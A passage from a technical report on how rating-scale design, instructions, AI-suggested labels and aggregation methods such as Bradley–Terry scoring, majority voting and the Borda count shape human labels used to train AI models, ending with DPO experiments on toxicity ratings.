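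Random ordering is the usual remedy for order effects, but some projects cannot use it, such as those using active learning, where a model chooses the items whose labels would help it most. Beck advises weighing the savings from this method against the bias it may introduce. In moral ratings, for example, a run of terrible acts might make the father's behaviour look mild.

### Personal views and written criteria

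The instructions had the largest effect on agreement in these experiments. Röttger and colleagues took 200 tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one. They randomly divided 60 people in Britain into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled all the tweets in the same order.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
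| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed criteria; ignore personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters with detailed criteria agreed far more than those asked the personal question. Assignment to the groups was random, so rater skill does not explain the difference, and the people who reached 0.78 would probably have scored about 0.20 with the personal question. A change in the mix of answers does not explain it either, because the percentages and kappas imply that the less common answer made up about a fifth of the labels in each group.

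The detailed criteria changed the question the raters were answering. Careful people can differ in their personal views of a post, but they should usually reach the same answer when they apply the criteria. Raters would agree even more if they were told to mark every post containing a word from a fixed list, but their labels might be even less informative about which posts people find hateful.

Raters in the third group heard about "criteria" but had only a brief definition, and they disagreed about as much as those who gave personal opinions. Raters in both groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. These results show that objective-sounding wording is not enough to make a question objective. Tasks such as *MM-SCALE* resemble this condition because they neither ask for a personal view nor supply a rule, and their raters probably give personal views anyway.

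The size of the effect may differ in other projects. The researchers tested only one set of guidelines. They also chose posts that had already divided people, which probably lowered agreement in the groups without detailed criteria. A moral rule might also leave more cases undecided than a definition of hate speech does.

Researchers can also raise consistency by asking raters to predict other people's answers. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, describe an experiment by Hube and colleagues in which raters judged whether statements on controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. Raters gave more consistent labels when they were asked to answer as they believed most other raters would. This too is a different task from giving one's own judgement, since someone who objects to the father's behaviour may correctly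 predict that most people will accept it.

### The number of points on a scale

Experiments have not established a best number of points on a rating scale. In the research on human raters that Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) review in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, some studies suggest that extra points make a scale more reliable, while others find that very fine scales can make answers less consistent. Continuous scales and scales with separate points tend to produce different ratings of the same things, but neither has proved consistently more reliable or valid.

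A simple calculation suggests why extra points may not help much. Suppose people's views are spread evenly between two extremes, and they divide this range into $K$ equal parts, one for each point on the scale. The share of the variance in their views that the answers preserve is

$$1 - \frac{1}{K^2}$$

If raters' views are spread evenly from unacceptable to acceptable, sorting them into k equal categories preserves 1 − 1/k² of their variance. This is 75% for a yes-or-no question, 89% for three points, 96% for five and 98% for seven. Going from two points to five therefore helps considerably, but going from five to seven, or even to a slider with 101 positions, adds very little. Inconsistency in a rater's own answers could easily outweigh that gain. Real views are not spread evenly, though, and if most items are close to acceptable, extra points near that end could be worth more than the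 formula suggests.

The numbers printed on a scale also affect people's answers. Jo and colleagues describe a study by Schwarz and colleagues in which people answered the same question on a scale from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5, with the same end labels on both scales. People chose the lower half less often when it had negative numbers. They read 0 as the absence of a quality and −5 as the presence of its opposite. In another study, people gave more positive answers on a scale from −3 to +3 than on one from 1 to 7.

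Moral scales vary in this way. *MM-SCALE* uses a scale from 1 to 5, and *Value Entanglement* uses one from −10 to +10. A rater who gives the father a 2 out of 5 might hesitate to give him a −1 on a scale from −2 to +2, although both are the second-lowest point on their scales. None of these studies tested whether this happens when people rate moral acceptability.

There is less evidence about midpoints and options for the undecided. A "don't know" option lets undecided raters avoid taking a side, but Beck considers its value unclear and warns that raters may use it whenever they feel slight doubt.

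Jo and colleagues had five language models score the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of texts on 16 scales that differed in length, numbering and whether decimals were allowed. Changing one of these features moved a score by about a tenth of the scale on average. When the researchers divided the scores into low, middle and high, about 20% of texts changed category. Detailed scoring criteria did not reduce these shifts.

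Rounding explains some of the movement in scores. If scores were spread evenly and a model had to round them to three points, the scores would move by an eighth of the scale on average, and about 17% of texts would change category. But rounding can't explain the effect of negative numbers, which was especially large for toxicity. Toxicity was the only quality tested that runs from none to a lot instead of between two opposites. Moral acceptability could be read either way, so the numbering might matter for it as well. These results concern language models, and people may react differently.

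### Sliders

Raters may not use the many positions a slider offers. In the Estonian project, three people rated 1,000 texts on a slider from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Gailit and colleagues chose a slider because they considered five- or seven-point scales too restrictive. One rater gave 391 texts a 0 and 234 a 100, so nearly two thirds of her answers were at the ends. The other two used the extremes less.

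Correlations between the raters were 0.53 to 0.63. In a pilot with two other people and 60 texts, the correlation was 0.86, but a third of those texts were news stories and opinion pieces chosen partly for their contrast. Raters did not give noticeably lower confidence ratings to the texts they disagreed on, so asking people how sure they are may be a poor way to find disputed texts.

Two of the raters scored 250 texts again after four months, mostly texts on which one rater had originally been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The correlation between the two raters was 0.68, much higher than for the same texts the first time. This doesn't show that they had improved, because texts chosen for their large disagreements will include some ratings that were unusual for the person who gave them, and rating those texts again tends to bring the scores closer together. The new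 correlation is close to the 0.63 the two raters had reached on the full set. Their second scores correlated with their own first scores at only 0.58 and 0.42.

The Estonian raters did not also use a shorter scale, so the project can't show whether a slider raises or lowers agreement. It does show that a slider with 101 positions does not necessarily record that many distinguishable levels of opinion.

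### Shorter scales and merged scales

Merging the points of a long scale can produce different labels from giving raters a short one. If a developer merges ratings of 3 and above, the father's ratings of 2, 4 and 3 become one "unacceptable" and two "acceptable", but the rater who answered 3 might have said no to a yes-or-no question. Raters answering a yes-or-no question decide for themselves where acceptable begins, while a developer who merges points applies the same cutoff to a lenient rater's 3 and a strict rater's 3.

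A developer therefore can't infer from agreement on merged labels how well raters would agree on a yes-or-no question. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, by contrast, replaced a five-point scale with a four-point one that raters actually used. Alpha rose, but the comparison is between a preliminary test and the final labelling, so other changes may have contributed.

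A proper test would randomly assign people to yes-or-no, five-point, seven-point and slider versions of the same moral scenarios, then ask them again later. None of these studies did that, so a developer who wants yes-or-no labels has no good evidence on whether to ask for them directly or to merge answers from a finer scale. Such a test would not show how merged labels affect a trained model.

### Rating AI responses and choosing between them

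Developers who train on preferences can ask people to rate each response or to choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared these methods on 500 pairs of responses from a small language model. Thirteen people rated single responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality, including accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Another thirteen saw the responses in pairs and picked the better one or answered "equal". The researchers combined three people's answers for each method, and converted the ratings into preferences by checking which response scored higher.

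They report that the two methods disagreed on nearly 60% of the pairs, but most of these cases involved a tie.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same answer | 40.6% |
| One method gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two methods produced different winners for about one pair in seven, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

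Much of this inconsistency is probably ordinary disagreement between people, since different people used each method. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices comes to about the same, 63.1%. The comparison is imperfect because combined answers from three people should be steadier than one person's, so the method may have caused some of the contradictions. But 60% is far too high an estimate of the method's effect.

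An AI rater removes the differences between people. GPT-3.5, now several generations old, used both methods on about 42,000 pairs. The methods produced opposite winners for 9% of pairs, and only one method produced a tie for another 49%. Some of these ties arose because the researchers recorded "equal" whenever swapping the order of the responses changed the model's choice.

Ratings and choices contradicted each other more often when the responses were close in quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people then focus on different qualities depending on whether they are rating or choosing, and conclude that people rate dense responses higher but care more about accuracy when choosing. In one of their own examples, however, the people choosing preferred the denser response and found the other dull, while the people rating marked the denser one down for its density. The evidence for any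 particular shift in priorities is therefore weak.

In another test, raters saw both responses in a pair together and scored each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those based on separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate as when raters chose between the responses. If the method matters, the reason may be that raters see the responses side by side, as in the experiments on joint moral judgment, rather than that they choose one instead of scoring both.

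Whether people rate responses or choose between them can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 responses to new prompts. People then evaluated the selected responses against those of a reference model. When people chose between responses, those selected by the reward model trained on choices won 45.1% of comparisons, compared with 39.2% for the one trained on ratings and 33.9% for responses picked at random. When people rated the responses instead, the two reward models improved on random picks by about the same amount, 4.3 and 5 percentage points.

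The six-point difference is suggestive, but its margin of error is wide because the test had only 553 prompts. Each tie gave both sides half a point, and ratings usually produce more ties, which would make any real gap look smaller.

Hettiachchi and colleagues cite other research on hate speech in which raters found scales easy to use, but comparisons, such as picking the best and worst of several items, led to better models. For moral judgments, that advantage has to be weighed against the fact that comparisons don't show when a rater finds all the options unacceptable.

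### Labels suggested by a model

Some labelling tools show raters an AI model's answer and ask them to confirm or correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice with 410 raters. In the main task, raters marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt in each version. One version had no suggestions, and the others showed GPT-4's labels as a list of "suggested tags", as tags "from AI", or as answers already highlighted.

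The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of the five raters also applied was 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. The share that all five applied rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the answers were already highlighted. Telling raters that the suggested labels came from AI did not prevent the effect. Raters became more confident but no faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

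GPT-4's suggestions changed the results. Without them, a majority of raters found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts. When GPT-4's tags appeared as a list, a majority found it in 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unassisted raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions.

A shared suggestion can raise agreement even if it contains no information about the item. Suppose each rater copies the suggestion with probability $s$ and otherwise judges alone, and that the raters and the model use each label equally often overall. Kappa between two raters is then

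$$\kappa = s^2 + 2s(1-s)\,\kappa_m + (1-s)^2\,\kappa_0$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the kappa between two unassisted raters, and $\kappa_m$ is the kappa between an unassisted rater and the model. If the model labels items at random, $\kappa_m$ is 0, and raters with a $\kappa_0$ of 0.30 who copy 80% of the suggestions reach a kappa of 0.65. But the correlation between the label each rater records and the one she would have given alone falls from 1 to 0.2. Hiring more raters does not help, because they all copy the same errors.

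Real suggestions are better than random ones, and some may improve the labels. With 20 themes to consider, raters could easily overlook one they would accept if reminded of it. In that case, some of the resulting agreement would be genuine. Raters with suggestions also did no worse on test questions about the themes, so they had probably not stopped reading. But the experiment can't separate useful reminders from copying, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that high agreement is reassuring only if the model understands each theme better than the raters do. That would be especially hard to establish for moral acceptability, because there are no agreed answers to check the model against.

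The effort needed to reject a suggestion also affects whether raters correct it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and Kreuter, 2025) found, on a less subjective task, that people corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right value as well as flag the mistake. People who were more sceptical of AI judged the suggestions more accurately. *MM-SCALE*'s reconfirmation step similarly made disagreeing with the model more work than agreeing, although its raters had already given their own answer.

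Beck notes that several studies found suggested labels harmless but measured quality by agreement between raters, which is misleading when the raters all saw the same suggestions. A better test would randomly vary the suggestion each rater sees for an item and include some raters who see none. If the ratings follow the suggestions, at least part of the agreement comes from the model that suggested the labels.

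## What preference learning assumes when raters disagree

Some raters will prefer one response and some the other, however carefully a developer designs the interface. Preference learning usually combines their choices into a single score for each response. This makes sense if the raters share a standard and sometimes misapply it. But raters with opposed standards can produce the same labels as raters who share a standard and make mistakes, so the scores do not distinguish the two cases.

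### How a split vote becomes a score

The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often raters prefer response A to response B from the gap between their scores, $d = r_A - r_B$. If a share $p$ of raters chose A, training looks for the gap that makes those choices most probable, which means minimizing

$$L(d) = -p\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The minimum is where $\sigma(d) = p$, so

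$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 60–40 split therefore gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a 90–10 split gives 2.20.

A gap of 0.41 can come from a group in which everyone is nearly indifferent and each person picks A 60% of the time, or from one in which 60% firmly favour A and 40% firmly favour B. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two, as in the repeat studies, but preference datasets seldom repeat a question. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that these datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so a reward model has to infer even the 60–40 split from similar pairs.

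The difference matters once a developer trains a language model on the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealized case in which training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{td}$, where $t$ is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If the starting model gives both responses equally often, a gap $d$ of 0.41 raises A's share to 60% when $t$ is 1, 88% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 10. Nobody in the indifferent group loses much, but 40% of people in the divided group almost never get the response they firmly favour.

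More pairwise data may not reveal the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. For example, if half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone ranked them at random.

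Some variants of the model give each rater a reliability, $\gamma_u$. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one in which rater $u$ prefers A with probability $\sigma(\gamma_u(r_A - r_B))$, so that inconsistent raters count for less. This helps with careless raters, but it still assumes one set of scores for everybody, so a rater who consistently holds a minority view could end up with a reliability near zero, like someone who clicks at random.

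### Majority labels

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote before fitting the scores. A 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote then become the same label, with no record of who dissented or how strongly.

Majority voting also exaggerates the fitted reward gap, and larger panels exaggerate it more. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of three will choose A 65% of the time, which raises the gap from 0.41 to 0.61. A panel of 101 will choose A about 98% of the time, which raises the gap to about 3.9.

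This exaggeration is desirable when the question has one right answer. If three raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of five raters is right 84% of the time and the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding raters makes the majority more accurate if each rater is right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time.

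An average accuracy of 70% can also be misleading. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on the easy half of the items and 45% on the hard half. A majority vote of three raters is right 99% of the time on the easy items but only 43% on the hard ones, or 71% overall. Voting raises average accuracy by only about one percentage point, and it makes the labels worse on the items where raters disagree most.

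If there is no shared answer, the 70% can't be an accuracy. It could only be the share of people who hold the more common view, and a bigger panel would show more reliably which view that is. Raters usually have an answer to converge on when they apply a written rule, but they may not when they give their own views about a teenager's privacy.

A developer might instead defend majority voting as fair in the way elections are. This defence doesn't depend on there being a right answer, but the panel must represent the people the model will affect. The defence is also weaker when the minority has much more to lose than the majority.

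### When the preferred response does more harm

Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of welfare from response A compared with response B, and 40% lose 10. If everyone chooses the response that is better for them, A wins 60–40 and scores 0.41 higher. But choosing A over B causes an average loss of 3.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a realistic version. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time but may leave others unaware of how they could afford college.

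The result depends on how consistently people choose. If the 60% who gain only 1 see little difference between the responses, some of them will pick B. A loses the overall vote once this group picks it less than 83% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. Inconsistency can therefore indicate how strong a preference is, and in the repeat studies, people wavered more when two options were close.

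Whitfill and Slocum object that consistency shows how obvious a difference is, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without a glaring spelling mistake to the same response with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same large gap in score.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better response. Five people did this for more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. This records how strong each rater's preference is, but it doesn't settle how to compare strength between raters. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which stops raters who name large amounts from dominating but would also shrink the answers of someone who has more at stake. In their own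 argument, they avoid the problem by treating the developer's preference as the only one that counts.

Money is an awkward measure for moral judgments. A rater who calls the father's behaviour unacceptable is not reporting a loss to herself, so it is unclear what an average of such judgments would measure.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. In their analysis, a response $a$ has utility $u(a,z)$ in hidden context $z$, and the rater picks the response with the higher utility in her context. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, and scores that can take any value. The reward model's fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count, a term from an old voting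 rule that here means the average chance that a response beats another one drawn at random.

Halpern and colleagues prove that ranking responses by their best-fit scores gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. These scores predict a win rate for each response that, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its actual average win rate must also be higher.

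Suppose an AI model can answer the father in three ways. It can tell him not to read the messages, suggest that he read them with his daughter, or help him read them secretly. 60% of the raters prefer these answers in that order. The other 40% think a parent needs to have some oversight, so they rank reading together first, reading secretly second, and not reading at all third.

| Response | Wins against "don't read" | Wins against "read together" | Wins against "read secretly" | Average | Fitted score |
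|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't read | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Read together | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Read secretly | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

"Read together" gets the highest score, although only 40% of raters prefer it to "don't read". The scores imply that 58% do, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three splits. If the developer had first reduced each pair to a majority label, "don't read" would have ranked first, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two options.

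Many people would welcome this result, because nobody ranks "read together" last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves, though the usual complaint is that it rewards bland responses.

A stronger objection is that the outcome depends on which other responses the developer happened to include. If "read secretly" were not in the dataset, "don't read" would beat "read together" by 60% to 40%. If those two responses appear equally often, "read together" ranks higher when more than a third of its comparisons are against "read secretly". Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so these proportions may reflect how a developer sampled responses more than what anyone prefers.

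Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely ranked "read together" last, its average would fall to 40% and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives people who want to influence a model a reason to misreport their views.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on its shape. This could hold for small differences in taste, but it is unlikely to hold for moral questions, because people differ far more about some responses than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

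A comparison records only which of two responses someone ranks higher. In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses that person could have seen. This hides, for example, how much more the Pell Grant matters to poorer students. But it also limits the influence of fanatics, and Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They suggest estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, which at least shows a developer where hidden context matters.

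### How much average welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad the result of preference learning can be when users disagree. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. Users differ in their utilities but share the same $\beta$, which measures how reliably they choose the response they prefer. A $\beta$ of about 4.6 means that a user choosing between a response with utility 1 and one with utility 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

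The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method does achieve, in the worst case over all populations. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

With $\beta$ at 4.6, this is 2.34. Even the best method can therefore promise only about 43% of the achievable welfare.

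Suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the others, while the remaining 81% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority choose the special response in 99% of comparisons, and the majority, who hardly care, still choose it in 39%. It therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other response. The comparisons can't be used to identify the special response, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08.

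Gölz and colleagues compare three training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model with a reward model, is equivalent to DPO in their analysis. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and instead searches for a model whose responses would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. The table gives the worst-case distortion when $\beta$ is 4.6.

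| Method | Free to move any distance from the starting model | Required to stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and has no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

RLHF does worse when training must stay close to the starting model, because its scores may reflect comparisons with responses that the model will rarely give. Suppose 96% of users get a utility of 1 from response C, 0.22 from A and 0 from B, while the other 4% get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. If nearly all comparisons involve C, B wins 4.9% of the time and A wins 4.6%, so B gets a higher score. If the starting model hardly ever produces C, and training must stay close to it, RLHF will shift the model towards B, even though B's average utility is 0.04 and A's is 0.21. Nash learning compares A with B directly, and A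 wins 70% of the time.

These worst-case guarantees don't show that Nash learning gives a better model in practice. In the example of the father, Nash learning would always choose "don't read" if it were free to. Whether that improves on "read together" depends on how much the 40% dislike "don't read". Gölz and colleagues also do not know how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model, which would rule out the mismatch in the example with C.

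The guarantees assume that people choose more consistently when more is at stake, which Whitfill and Slocum dispute. They concern average utility on a single prompt, with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is not enough for a divided population and leave fairness for later work.

### Whether pooling hides valid views

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that developers lose acceptable answers when they pool judgments into a single target. An AI model asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If 1957 gets more votes, a system that keeps only the winning answer cannot distinguish 1963 from a wrong answer.

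To look for such cases, Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more people. The researchers call the runners-up "hidden consensus".

The 79% is much weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged (625 of 963). If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of winning at least two of three votes, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. We would expect this result from people who find most answers good enough. Chua and colleagues reply that participants who accepted many responses were no more likely to choose unpopular ones, but random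 acceptance would produce that pattern too.

It is also unclear whether ordinary training would discard the runners-up. A reward model scores every response, and two responses with equal scores keep the relative probability they had in the starting model. The top responses tied on 41% of the prompts, so some of the "discarded" answers had as much support as the "winner". The objection applies better to developers who train hard on small differences in score, or who keep only the best response to each prompt.

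The underlying argument holds without the 79% figure. A low score may mean that a response is wrong or that it is right from the standpoint of fewer people, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Forcing raters to choose adds to this ambiguity because it records a winner even when they would have accepted both responses. But popularity doesn't establish that a view is valid either, and Chua and colleagues had no independent test of validity. The written justifications in their study are more useful here. For a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, everyone accepted a response with practical advice, and two of three people also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

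A better response resolves some of these conflicts. A model can mention both 1957 and 1963, for example, but it can't both help the father read the messages secretly and refuse to help him.

### Whether some labels record a preference at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether people have preferences before asking how to combine them. Some raters have no preference and answer only because the task demands it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice.

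If non-attitudes produce random labels, they narrow the gap between two responses' scores without reversing it. Suppose 80% of raters with a real preference choose A, but 40% of all labels are random. A's share falls to 68%, and the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. A reversal would require a bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer response.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated AI responses. They found 44 cases where someone rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

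All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, other pleasantries or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as a genuine but unsettled view. Their argument is mainly about value judgments, but their evidence that preferences are missing comes from content on which hardly anyone needs a preference. The classification also relied on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that greetings ended up as non-attitudes. Some of the rating changes may have been reasonable, since the same "You're welcome!" could deserve different scores after good advice and bad advice. The researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

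Their other main result comes from PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings for 150 requests. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100 and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But 13.2 points is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that. The paper's appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. The 17 reversals are 11% of the 150 requests, and the two counts together are almost 19%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them unless the analysis covered fewer requests. Two random halves of the raters would also disagree about some borderline requests.

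The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. A rater who gave every request about self-harm a 90 and every request about privacy a 30 would look more consistent than one who rated a worried question about self-harm differently from a request for encouragement to self-harm. Filtering by this measure could remove some of the most discerning raters.

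A smaller test gives more persuasive evidence that some moral judgments are unsettled. Raters saw three pairs of requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and in 17% of cases a rater's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The repeat studies give even better evidence because the same people answered the same question more than once.

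Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference can still be worth training on, as when someone picks A in 75% of contexts. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items and estimate that this would add 5% to 10% to the cost.

### The case for a single standard

Keeping every rater's label does not determine how a deployed model should respond when the father asks for help. The model could vary its answers in proportion to raters' views, but then the daughter's privacy would depend on chance. It could instead follow each user's own values, which works for matters of taste, but here the user is the father and his daughter has the most at stake.

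Some disagreement is also error, and pooling labels reduces it. A developer who kept every minority label would keep misreadings and careless clicks along with sincere dissent. In the repeat studies, between a third and most of the disagreement came from individual raters changing their own answers, and there is little reason to build a separate standard around an answer that the rater might not repeat.

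Pooled judgments can be reliable for broad questions even when individual labels are not. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons between responses from six AI models, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two groups often disagreed about particular comparisons but ranked the six models identically. The rankings matched partly because there were so few models. The paper estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

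Developers can choose a single standard other than the majority's or the one the Bradley–Terry model produces. Halpern and colleagues argue that developers should treat the rule for combining judgments as a choice about values and make it openly. A developer concerned about the 40% who lose 10 could rule out any response that a sizeable minority considers seriously harmful. Everyone would still get the same standard, but people with extreme views could block responses by exaggerating the harm.

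## Training experiments that compare ways of handling disagreement

A developer with several ratings of each item has to decide how much of the disagreement to keep in the training data. In one direct comparison, training on every rating worked much better than training on the majority vote. Training on the average rating worked almost as well as training on every rating, even though averaging discards the disagreement, so the experiment supports preserving disagreement less strongly than the majority-vote result alone would suggest.

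### What each method passes to training

The table shows what a model would receive for the father who reads his daughter's messages, whom three raters gave 2, 4 and 3.

| Method | Training data |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | No majority, so a random choice among 2, 3 and 4 |
| Averaging | One label, 3 |
| Unanimous items only | Nothing |
| One random rating | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Every rating | Three examples, labelled 2, 4 and 3 |
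| Soft label | One example, with a third of the weight on each of 2, 3 and 4 |
| Weighting by reliability | One label, 2.7 if the second rater counts a third as much as the others |
| One output per rater | 2 for the first rater's output, 4 for the second's and 3 for the third's |
| Distribution of scores | All three ratings, from which the model learns a centre and a spread |
| Chosen jury | All three ratings, with information about who gave them |

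A model with one output per rater shares most of its parameters across raters but has a separate final layer for each, so it can learn that a particular rater tends to be lenient. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on predictions of how individual raters would judge an item. The developer chooses an imaginary jury, such as six parents and six teenagers, and the system combines the verdicts it predicts for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores. Such a model might learn that a certain kind of item scores around 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

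Keeping every rating and using a soft label come to nearly the same thing. Suppose $m$ raters label an item, a share $p_k$ of them choose point $k$, and the model gives that point a probability of $q_k$. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each rater's answer $y_j$. Summed over the raters, it is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln q_{y_j} = -m\sum_k p_k\ln q_k$$

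The right-hand side is $m$ times the loss for a soft label, so both methods push the model's probabilities towards the share of raters who chose each label. They differ only in that keeping every rating gives more weight to items with more ratings.

Whether the disagreement survives training also depends on what the model can output. If it outputs a single number and training minimizes the squared error, it will learn to answer 3 from ratings of 2, 3 and 4, just as it would if they had been averaged first. DPO preserves a little more of the disagreement. If two raters prefer response A and one prefers B, training on all three choices leads to a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, between the two responses' scores, while training on a single majority label for A widens the gap for as long as training continues. Keeping every choice therefore gives a weaker preference for A, but the model still learns one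 ranking for everybody, so the problems with pooled scores remain.

### Five treatments of the same toxicity ratings

Ali and colleagues used the toxicity ratings from their survey of Americans and Germans to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all with their safety training removed or left out. They used DPO to make each model favour responses that people had rated less toxic. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows how the scores changed from before this fine-tuning, pooled over all seven models.

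| Ratings used | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a whole point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
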